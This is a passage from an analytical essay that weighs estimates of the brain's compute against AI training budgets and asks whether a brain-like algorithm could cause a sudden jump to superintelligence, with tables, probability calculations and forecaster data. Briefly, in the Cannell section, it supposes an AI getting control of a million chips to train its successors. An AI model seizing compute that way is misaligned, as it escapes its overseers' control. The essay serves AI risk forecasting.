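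A high estimate of the brain's compute is evidence against an overhang only if we also assume that no learner could do much better than the brain. Cannell defends something close to that assumption, although his own estimate is low.

### Cannell's case that the brain is nearly efficient

Cannell calls a design efficient when engineers can't improve it in one respect without making it worse in another. For example, a larger wing gives an aeroplane more lift but also more drag. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) and its sequel, he argues that the brain is close to efficient in this sense as a general-purpose learner, and that deep learning works in basically the same way as the brain.

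His main evidence is that two searches, one by evolution and one by human researchers, found the same solution. Over hundreds of millions of years, evolution reached similar solutions in the brains of distantly related animals. Researchers then took much less time to arrive at large neural networks that, like brains, roughly approximate Bayesian inference, the mathematically ideal way to revise beliefs as evidence comes in. A design that was better by many orders of magnitude would have to be so isolated and hard to find that both searches missed it. It would also have to run well on chips that engineers increasingly build for the present approach.

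He sees the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, which fits this case. He estimates that humans' larger brains and longer childhoods each triple the computation, for roughly ten times as much in total. In his account, that was enough for language, which let people accumulate knowledge across generations. He thinks this transition can happen only once.

He uses video games as an example of how quickly programmers learn to take full advantage of new hardware. Each generation of graphics chips made new techniques possible, and studios worked out what the chips could do within a few years. No programmer, however clever, will get Unreal Engine 5, a modern game engine, to run on a GeForce 2 from 2000. If AI is similar, existing chips can't hold decades of unused capability. The comparison is only partly convincing, because game programmers knew what picture they wanted and roughly how to calculate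 it, whereas AI researchers are still looking for a method.

Cannell and Byrnes both estimate that the brain performs around 10^14 useful operations per second, but Cannell expects training a human-level AI on GPUs to take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, 50 to 5,000 times Byrnes's figure. GPT-4's training compute, around 10^25 FLOP, falls in the middle of that range, so Cannell sees no large gap for a discovery to close. He says he has found potential savings of perhaps a few orders of magnitude, but he thinks developers will need much of those savings just to reach powerful AI.

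Results since 2023 fit Cannell's argument poorly. Grok 4 used five times the compute at the top of his range and GPT-6 Astra nearly ten times, yet models still learn new jobs less well than people do. Cannell attributed GPT-4's shortcomings to too few memory operations. By his count, a brain performs 10^23 to 10^25 of them in thirty years, but GPT-4's training performed only about 10^22 because GPUs calculate much faster than they fetch data. If Astra's training had the same balance of calculation to memory operations, it would have performed nearly 10^24, well within the brain's range, so this explanation is becoming harder to defend. Cannell also treats each year of smooth progress as evidence against a hidden, much better design, but the same reasoning makes each larger training run that doesn't produce a model that learns like a person evidence that something is missing.

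One commenter also objected that the same argument could have been used to show that humans would never far surpass other animals. Cannell's account of language answers this if the transition can happen only once, but he asserts that more than he demonstrates it. Another commenter argued that software alone must make a large difference, because Einstein was far more productive than an average person with about the same amount of computation. Cannell replied that fame exaggerates such differences. He sees no evidence that any of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived was ten times as capable as von Neumann, which suggests to him that ability levels off near the top.

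A third reply to *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* was that even if the brain is efficient, this need not limit AI, because a company can build a "brain" the size of a factory instead of one that fits in a skull. This is the strongest of the objections, because large AI companies already have data centers of that size. If the brain performs 10^14 FLOP/s, they would need only an algorithm as good as the brain's to run millions of copies or to train something much larger than a brain.

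Cannell himself does not rule out a fast jump. He estimated that a million GPUs, the world's supply in 2023, could perform about 10^26 FLOP a day, and he assumed that each generation of AI would take ten times as much training compute as the last. If human-level AI takes 10^26 FLOP, training the next generation would occupy all of those chips for nearly twelve days. If it takes only 10^24, the next two generations would together take little more than a day. He considered it unlikely that an AI could get control of so many chips. A single company may soon own that many, so his lower figure is more worrying now than when he wrote.

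### Why nobody has found the algorithm yet

An obvious objection is that if an algorithm worth trillions of dollars existed, someone should have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly many years after people could have had them, but he lists a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases. He also compares finding the algorithm to proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that remains unproved despite a million-dollar prize. The proof may turn out to be short and elegant and still be hard to find.

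A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggested a more specific reason, which is that training runs using as much compute as a human brain does in a lifetime have only recently become cheap. He put a lifetime at roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in 2025, and expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. Until recently, few researchers could afford to try many learning algorithms at full scale, so it isn't very surprising that they haven't found the right one.

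His figure corresponds to a brain running at 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and lower estimates weaken the explanation. The table assumes that prices fell before 2025 at the rate he expects afterwards, a factor of about 1.5 a year.

| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | Cost of one lifetime of learning in 2025 | Year it cost $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | $7,000 | about 2016 |
| 3 × 10^14 | $200,000 | 2025 |
| 10^15 | $700,000 | about 2028 |
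| 10^17 | $70 million | about 2040 |

Byrnes's 2 × 10^22 FLOP would have cost about $13,000 in 2025 and $200,000 in about 2018. University groups have therefore been able to afford such runs for years, so the price of compute can't explain why they haven't succeeded. This is compatible with Byrnes's view that researchers are short of ideas rather than chips and make most of their progress on toy models. But a low brain estimate, which makes the possible jump larger, also weakens his argument by making the long failure to find the algorithm harder to explain. The failure is easy to explain if the estimate is higher, but then the jump still to come is smaller.

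### From a large gap to a sudden jump

A large efficiency gap doesn't imply that AI would cross it quickly. In the most detailed reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects researchers to have a poor version of the new algorithm well before they have a good one. The poor version might need 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts. At a brain estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s, that is 10^26 FLOP, so a leading company would make it work first, probably in combination with language models. Greenblatt expects someone with a much bigger cluster to have automated a large part of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

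If researchers then improved the algorithm at the rates estimated for existing AI, removing a 1,000-fold inefficiency would take over six years at a factor of 3 a year, or about 20 months at a factor of 60 a year. Byrnes doubts that those rates would apply. In a note added in July 2026, he says the usual picture of language models improving through a long series of algorithmic gains is somewhat misleading. To the extent that the picture is true, he attributes it to language models' reliance on data and compute, which he thinks a brain-like AI wouldn't share. He also expects researchers to make the new algorithm run efficiently while it is still a toy, before anyone outside the field takes an interest.

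Greenblatt also rejects the inference that if the core is simple, the final stretch of development will be short. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet the field needed many years of work to get from the basic idea to current systems.

Another commenter made a similar point from evolution. Natural selection keeps a change only if it helps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of parts that were each useful on their own. If there are about 20 such parts, researchers might build something impressive with a few of them and then spend years on the rest, though the commenter allowed that one part might provide most of the value. Someone else objected that researchers may not find the parts in the order evolution did. If you copy a modern steam engine piece by piece, it may do nothing until you add the last piece, even though engineers developed it gradually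 from cruder working machines.

Byrnes accepts that early versions will work badly, but he argues that they won't impress anyone until they can do something language models can't, and that by then researchers will have nearly all the parts. This is plausible for the early parts. A partial algorithm that helps a fish find food doesn't compete commercially with a language model, so evolution's gradual progress needn't show up as gradual progress in AI. But his argument doesn't explain why the remaining parts should be easy. Byrnes expects them to be because he can't think of an obstacle to superintelligence that wouldn't also have stopped the AI from becoming impressive. Greenblatt names one, the time it takes to make an inefficient algorithm efficient.

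Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree about learning from human examples. Language models reached a useful level quickly by imitating human text. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would have to work its way up without that help, and that once it could reach human level that way, it could continue past it. Greenblatt sees no reason why developers couldn't add imitation to the new algorithm to get useful results sooner, which would spread the progress over a longer period. Byrnes replied with the example of an imaginary student, Alice, who would probably understand less if she automatically repeated whatever she heard Bob say in a given situation instead of asking what he meant. But developers could choose when the AI imitates and when it asks, so the example doesn't rule out a useful mixture of the two.

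Byrnes cites AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself, as a system that needed little extra work to go from skilled to far beyond human level. Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in training compute improved its play by 2 to 4 standard deviations of human ability. (In a normal distribution, someone 2 standard deviations above average is better than about 98% of people.) He also estimates that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play took 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase when models are near the level of the best people.

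The budget ratio measures how much extra compute a developer could use immediately if it had an algorithm as efficient as the brain's. With a brain estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s, Grok 4's compute is 5,000 times what a person uses in a lifetime. The table assumes that one lifetime of compute produces an average person and that Greenblatt's rates continue to hold.

| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | Compute compared with one lifetime | Gain at 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase | Gain at 4 per tenfold increase |
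|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 5,000 times | 4.4 | 15 |
| 10^15 | 500 times | 3.2 | 11 |
| 10^17 | 5 times | 0.8 | 2.8 |

Greenblatt places the best human Go player about 4.5 standard deviations above the median, and a strongly superhuman program at 7.5. At the slower rate, the AI would go from average to about the level of a world champion, even with a brain estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s. At the faster rate, it would far surpass any person with an estimate of 10^14 or 10^15, but would fall short of the best human with 10^17. A sudden jump to superintelligence therefore requires both a low brain estimate and a new algorithm that improves with extra compute about as much as AlphaZero did. Nobody can measure that improvement before the algorithm exists.

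Go and chess also offer some support for slower progress. Although AlphaZero learned quickly, the field took many years to get from weak amateur programs to champions. Byrnes suggested comparing language models to the older Go programs and the new algorithm to AlphaGo, which overtook them. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison counts against the picture of a lone programmer with a gaming card, because strong Go programs already existed and a large company used a lot of hardware to beat the best players.

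Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, provided no larger group gets there first. He gives about a 10% chance to a less extreme event, a sudden advance worth at least two years of AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research. Such an advance would be equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 400. He mainly expects the transition to take from six months to a few years, possibly a decade. One commenter on Cannell's sequel expected something similar without a new paradigm, with human researchers and AI systems together perhaps improving software about 100-fold in 6 to 12 months. An improvement of that size would shock most industries, but people would have some time to notice and respond.

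Byrnes and Greenblatt make different predictions. If a new kind of AI starts doing valuable work that language models can't do, and more than two years later it still hasn't become superintelligent despite serious effort, Byrnes will have been wrong about the sudden jump. He could still be right about how little computation the brain needs.

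## Turning the range of estimates into probabilities

Each version of the sudden-jump argument that uses the brain as evidence can be right only if the brain's rate of computation, *F*, is below a certain limit. The limit is 10^14 FLOP/s if the AI has to run on one gaming GPU, and 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s if a leading company trains it with Grok 4's compute. Under three simple probability distributions for *F*, the chance that it is below the lower limit ranges from 8% to 42%, and the chance that it is below the higher limit ranges from 39% to almost 100%.

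A single best guess hides this spread, so it can make a conclusion look more certain than it is. At 10^15 FLOP/s, for example, training Grok 4 took 500 times as much compute as a lifetime of learning. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), a paper about why we see no sign of aliens, uses a toy example to show how badly best guesses can mislead. The example multiplies nine factors, each with a best guess of 0.1, to get a one-in-a-billion chance that intelligent life arises at a given star. With enough stars, an empty galaxy then seems almost impossible. But if each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, an empty galaxy is quite plausible. The two methods give probabilities of an empty galaxy that differ by more than 42 orders of magnitude.

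### Three distributions

Estimates of *F* differ by multiplicative factors, so it is easier to work with their base-10 exponents. An estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s becomes 15, and a factor-of-100 error in either direction becomes plus or minus 2. The higher limit, 5 × 10^17, becomes 17.7.

The narrow curve is a bell curve centred on 15 with a standard deviation of 1, so there is about a two-thirds chance that *F* is between 10^14 and 10^16. The higher limit, 17.7, is 2.7 standard deviations above the centre, and 99.7% of the curve is below it. The lower limit, 14, is one standard deviation below the centre, and 16% of the curve is below it.

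The wide curve has the same centre but puts 10% of the probability above 10^21, a rough fit to Carlsmith's stated credences. In any bell curve, 10% of the probability is more than 1.28 standard deviations above the centre. The distance from 15 to 21 is 6, so the standard deviation is 6 ÷ 1.28 ≈ 4.7. The calculation is then:

- Higher limit: (17.7 − 15) ÷ 4.7 ≈ 0.57 standard deviations above the centre, or 72%
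- Lower limit: (14 − 15) ÷ 4.7 ≈ 0.21 standard deviations below the centre, or 42%

The equal-weight distribution treats every power of ten from 10^13 to 10^25 as equally likely. It spans 12 powers of ten, of which 4.7 are below the higher limit and 1 is below the lower one. The probability of falling below the higher limit is therefore 4.7 ÷ 12 ≈ 39%, and the probability of falling below the lower one is 1 ÷ 12 ≈ 8%.

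In an appendix, Carlsmith gives more detailed probabilities, which can be used to check all three. These probabilities are for the least compute that could run one kind of brain model, with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each doing roughly the job of its biological counterpart.

| FLOP/s | Carlsmith | Narrow curve | Wide curve | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | 15% | 2% | 33% | 0% |
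| 10^13 to 10^15 | 30% | 48% | 17% | 17% |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 30% | 48% | 17% | 17% |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | 20% | 2% | 23% | 33% |
| Above 10^21 | 5% | 0% | 10% | 33% |

The narrow curve greatly understates the uncertainty. It gives a one-in-a-billion chance that *F* is above 10^21, although the network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a neuron implies 2 × 10^21 for the whole brain. There are good reasons to doubt that figure, but they don't justify a probability that low.

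The wide curve gives too much probability to very low values. Bell curves are symmetrical, so one that puts 10% of the probability above 10^21 FLOP/s must also put 10% below 10^9. At 10^9 FLOP/s, the brain would perform one operation per neuron every 86 seconds. The curve also gives a 7% chance that the brain performs no more than 10^8 operations per second, about as many as a good home computer in 1995.

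Carlsmith's reasons for a long upper tail don't apply at the lower end. He worries that the experts who rule out high figures could be wrong, and that the brain's chemistry may easily do what takes a computer a great deal of computation. For *F* to be below even 10^13, most of the compute requirements have to be low at once. Either his count of spikes has to be too high or a spike has to need less than one FLOP, and learning has to add almost nothing. He also has the impression that many experts would consider that range too low. His own probabilities are lopsided. They match a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 2.3 between 10^13 and 10^17, and one with a standard deviation of about 4 between 10^17 and 10^21.

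A heavy lower tail would be more reasonable if *F* meant the least compute that any program would need, whether or not it resembled a brain. Byrnes quotes a 2018 remark by Paul Christiano that a brain much smaller than an insect's is enough to play chess much better than a person. Nobody knows whether a program could also do science with far less compute than a human brain uses.

Spreading the probability within each of Carlsmith's ranges evenly over the powers of ten gives a 78% chance that *F* is below the higher limit and a 30% chance that it is below the lower one. The wide curve therefore gives a similar probability for the version in which a leading company trains the AI, but its probability for the gaming GPU is too high. Carlsmith's figures are probably the best of the four, though he says they kept changing even in the last stages of his work.

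### Adding the other uncertainties

Whether a training run exceeds a lifetime learning budget also depends on the learning period *T* and the training compute *C*. How much a brain-like algorithm would save in practice depends on two more quantities, the performance correction and the hardware penalty. The practical saving is how many times less GPU time the brain's algorithm would need than deep learning to reach human ability:

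Practical saving = (*C* × performance correction) ÷ (*F* × *T* × hardware penalty)

When the quantities are written as powers of ten, multiplying them means adding their exponents, and dividing them means subtracting their exponents. If the errors in the exponents are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up, even for the exponents being subtracted.

The table uses Carlsmith's probabilities for *F* and extends each of his two open-ended ranges by two powers of ten. The other rows are illustrative assumptions, based on the range of learning periods, the accuracy Epoch AI expects of a "likely" compute estimate, and the penalties for running a brain-like algorithm on GPUs. A 90% range covers about 3.3 standard deviations.

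| Quantity | Assumed 90% range | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain estimate, *F* | Carlsmith's probabilities | 2.8 | 7.84 |
| Learning period, *T* | 4.2 × 10^8 to 10^9 seconds | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Training compute, *C* | A factor of 10 either way | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Performance correction | A factor of 100 either way | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| Hardware penalty | 1 to 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Total | | 3.2 | 10.46 |

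The brain estimate accounts for three-quarters of the total variance. Knowing Grok 4's training compute exactly would reduce the overall standard deviation only from 3.23 to 3.18.

The central estimate starts with 26.7 for Grok 4's training compute and subtracts 15.7 for the average exponent of *F*, 8.8 for the learning period and 1.5 for the hardware penalty. This leaves an exponent of 0.7, or a fivefold saving. The performance correction doesn't change this estimate, because its assumed range is centred on a factor of 1. The range within one standard deviation runs from an algorithm that needs about 350 times more GPU time than deep learning to one that needs 8,000 times less. Treating the total as a bell curve gives a 58% chance of any saving and a 24% chance of a saving of at least 1,000 times.

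With the narrow curve for *F*, the total variance is only 3.62, and the performance correction is the largest part of it. For someone confident in the brain estimate, the main uncertainty is therefore how much extra training a model would need to match a person. Under the narrow curve, Grok 4's training almost certainly took more compute than a lifetime of learning, but there is only a 77% chance that the brain's algorithm would save any GPU time.

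Cotra carried her uncertainty through in a similar way. For the lifetime anchor, she multiplied her whole distribution for the brain's compute by 10^9 seconds, then by a distribution for how much worse AI methods are at learning. This second distribution was centred on her factor of 1,000, with a standard deviation of about five powers of ten and a longer tail on the high side. Its variance of about 25 is more than three times that of Carlsmith's probabilities for *F*. For her question, which was about the algorithms of 2020, uncertainty about the brain therefore matters less than uncertainty about the quality of the algorithms.

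Adding variances overstates the total if two errors tend to cancel. Cannell's 10^14 FLOP/s with a hardware penalty and his 10^17 without one can lead to the same cost, so the uncertainty in the product of *F* and the penalty is smaller than the table implies.

It can also understate the total. In Cotra's hypotheses about conventional neural networks, a model that does ten times as much computation per second also needs about ten times as much data, so its training takes about 100 times as much compute. An error in the model's size therefore counts twice. If that error has a standard deviation of 1, it contributes a variance of 4, whereas two independent errors of that size would contribute 2.

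### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to average the raw figures. The eight brain estimates compared earlier with training runs range from 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Their average is 1.25 × 10^24, an eighth of the largest estimate, and the other seven hardly affect it. Without the largest, the average falls nearly 800-fold. Averaging the exponents instead gives about 10^18, and dropping the largest estimate then lowers the result only ninefold. The wide curve is an extreme case, with a median of 10^15 FLOP/s but a raw average of about 10^40, far more than the brain's energy supply could support on any reasonable assumption. An average close to the highest figure in the list is a sign of this error.

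Averaging the exponents of published estimates doesn't turn them into a probability distribution. Half of those eight estimates are below 5 × 10^17, but this doesn't mean there is a 50% chance that *F* is. Three of the eight are Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of simulation, which they did not claim were equally likely to be needed. Adding their single-molecule level, at 10^43, would lower the share of estimates below 5 × 10^17 to 44% without adding information about the brain. Other estimates use some of the same inputs, such as the number of synapses, so they aren't independent.

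The equal-weight distribution has the same weakness, because its results depend on the chosen endpoints. If it ended at 10^21 instead of 10^25, the chance that *F* is below the higher limit would rise from 39% to 59%. If it covered AI Impacts' full list, from 10^12 to 10^28, the chance would be 36%.

A related error is to combine estimates of the compute needed to simulate the brain with estimates of the compute that would be enough to match its performance. An estimate probably contains this error if it changes when someone proposes a more detailed simulation without new evidence that the detail matters to thought. The high figures are relevant only if intelligence depends on the biological detail they include, and that possibility can have its own probability. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that the narrow curve is right and a 20% chance that intelligence requires a detailed simulation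 at 10^18 FLOP/s or more. The chance that *F* is below 5 × 10^17 is then 0.8 × 99.7%, or about 80%. Stating the 20% separately lets other people dispute it directly, which they can't do if it only makes the curve wider.

Confusing FLOP/s with FLOP can produce very large, meaningless ratios. Dividing GPT-4's training compute of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP by a brain's 10^15 FLOP/s gives 2.1 × 10^10 seconds, or about 670 years of brain activity. This is a length of time, so it would be wrong to report that GPT-4 used 21 billion times as much computation as a brain. Redoing the calculation in hours instead of seconds is a simple test, because a genuine ratio would stay the same.

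Converting a rate into a training total can also go wrong. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes notes that a brain takes about 20 times as much computation to become a competent 20-year-old engineer's as it does to work for a year. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, suggested that the corresponding factor for AI might be several hundred million. Applying the AI factor to the brain's rate gives a training total about seven orders of magnitude higher than the brain's own.

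The hardest error to notice is using a low brain estimate in one part of an argument and a high one in another. At 10^14 FLOP/s, Grok 4's training compute is 5,000 times a lifetime budget, which makes deep learning look very wasteful. The same person might also cite Sandberg and Bostrom's projections to argue that computers won't be powerful enough for human-level AI for decades. As AI Impacts reports them, $1 million would buy enough computing power for an electrophysiological simulation by 2033 at the earliest if supercomputer trends continue, or by 2068 with ordinary computers. But those dates assume 10^22 FLOP/s, a hundred million times the estimate behind the first claim. At 10^22, Grok 4's training used a twenty-thousandth of a lifetime's computation. Writing the value of *F* next to each claim makes the inconsistency easy to see.

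### What people have forecast

Members of the forecasting site Metaculus have been estimating the compute needed for human-level intelligence since 2019, in answer to a question by Anthony Aguirre, *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability...* (2019). The median was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s in January 2023, with 108 forecasters. It was 1.1 × 10^17 in February 2025 and 1.6 × 10^17 in November 2025, when there were 126 forecasters. The middle half of the November distribution ran from 3.5 × 10^14 to 5.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, with 7% of the probability below 10^12 and 4% above 10^26.

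Interpolating between these figures on a logarithmic scale gives about a 55% chance that the answer is below 5 × 10^17 and about a 21% chance that it is below 10^14. The forecasters' estimates therefore support the sudden-jump argument less than Carlsmith's do.

However, they are answering a somewhat different question. The machine in *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?* (Aguirre, 2019) could be a full brain emulation, an AI that passes a strong Turing test, or another system that matches human intelligence. A forecaster who expects an emulation to come first has reason to give a high figure even if a brain-like algorithm would need much less compute. Aguirre asked the question mainly to collect estimates, and it may not resolve until 2075, so forecasters can't expect to learn soon whether they were right.

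Byrnes thinks the January 2023 median was at least three and a half orders of magnitude too high. He suspects that forecasters assumed there would be no important new algorithms before human-level AI. He also notes that the question sets a lower standard than his own, which is science at von Neumann's level. A huge language model might meet the lower standard by brute force, in which case a high forecast could be correct without contradicting him.

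He found only one specific argument for such high numbers in the comments. Aguirre would be surprised if the brain were not within a couple of orders of magnitude of the Landauer limit, which would put the brain at roughly 10^20 FLOP/s if each FLOP erases one bit. Byrnes replied that an axon uses energy along its whole length to move a signal from one place to another without computing anything. This is a good objection because it shows that the brain spends energy on things other than the irreversible computation the limit covers.

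Byrnes gives a 75% probability that a human-level AI could run on one PC with an RTX 4090, and 85% that it could run on a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033, with the AI allowed to run at a fifth of human speed. He lowered both figures slightly after Cannell criticised a draft. Ten years of better chips and a fivefold slower AI add only ten percentage points, so most of his remaining doubt must be about errors too large for these allowances to cover. He thinks the most likely such error is that researchers miss an important principle that the brain uses to save computation, and make up for it with scale. The AI could then need more than a gaming PC even if his estimate of the brain's compute is correct.

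Byrnes's 75% is much higher than the probability that *F* is at most 10^14, which is 30% with Carlsmith's figures and between 8% and 42% with the three simple distributions. With Byrnes's proposed discount of 100, the AI would still run on the card if *F* were as high as 10^16. The probability that *F* is at most 10^16 is 60% with Carlsmith's figures, 84% with the narrow curve, 58% with the wide curve and 25% with equal weights. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's probabilities can therefore get near 75% only by also accepting the discount.
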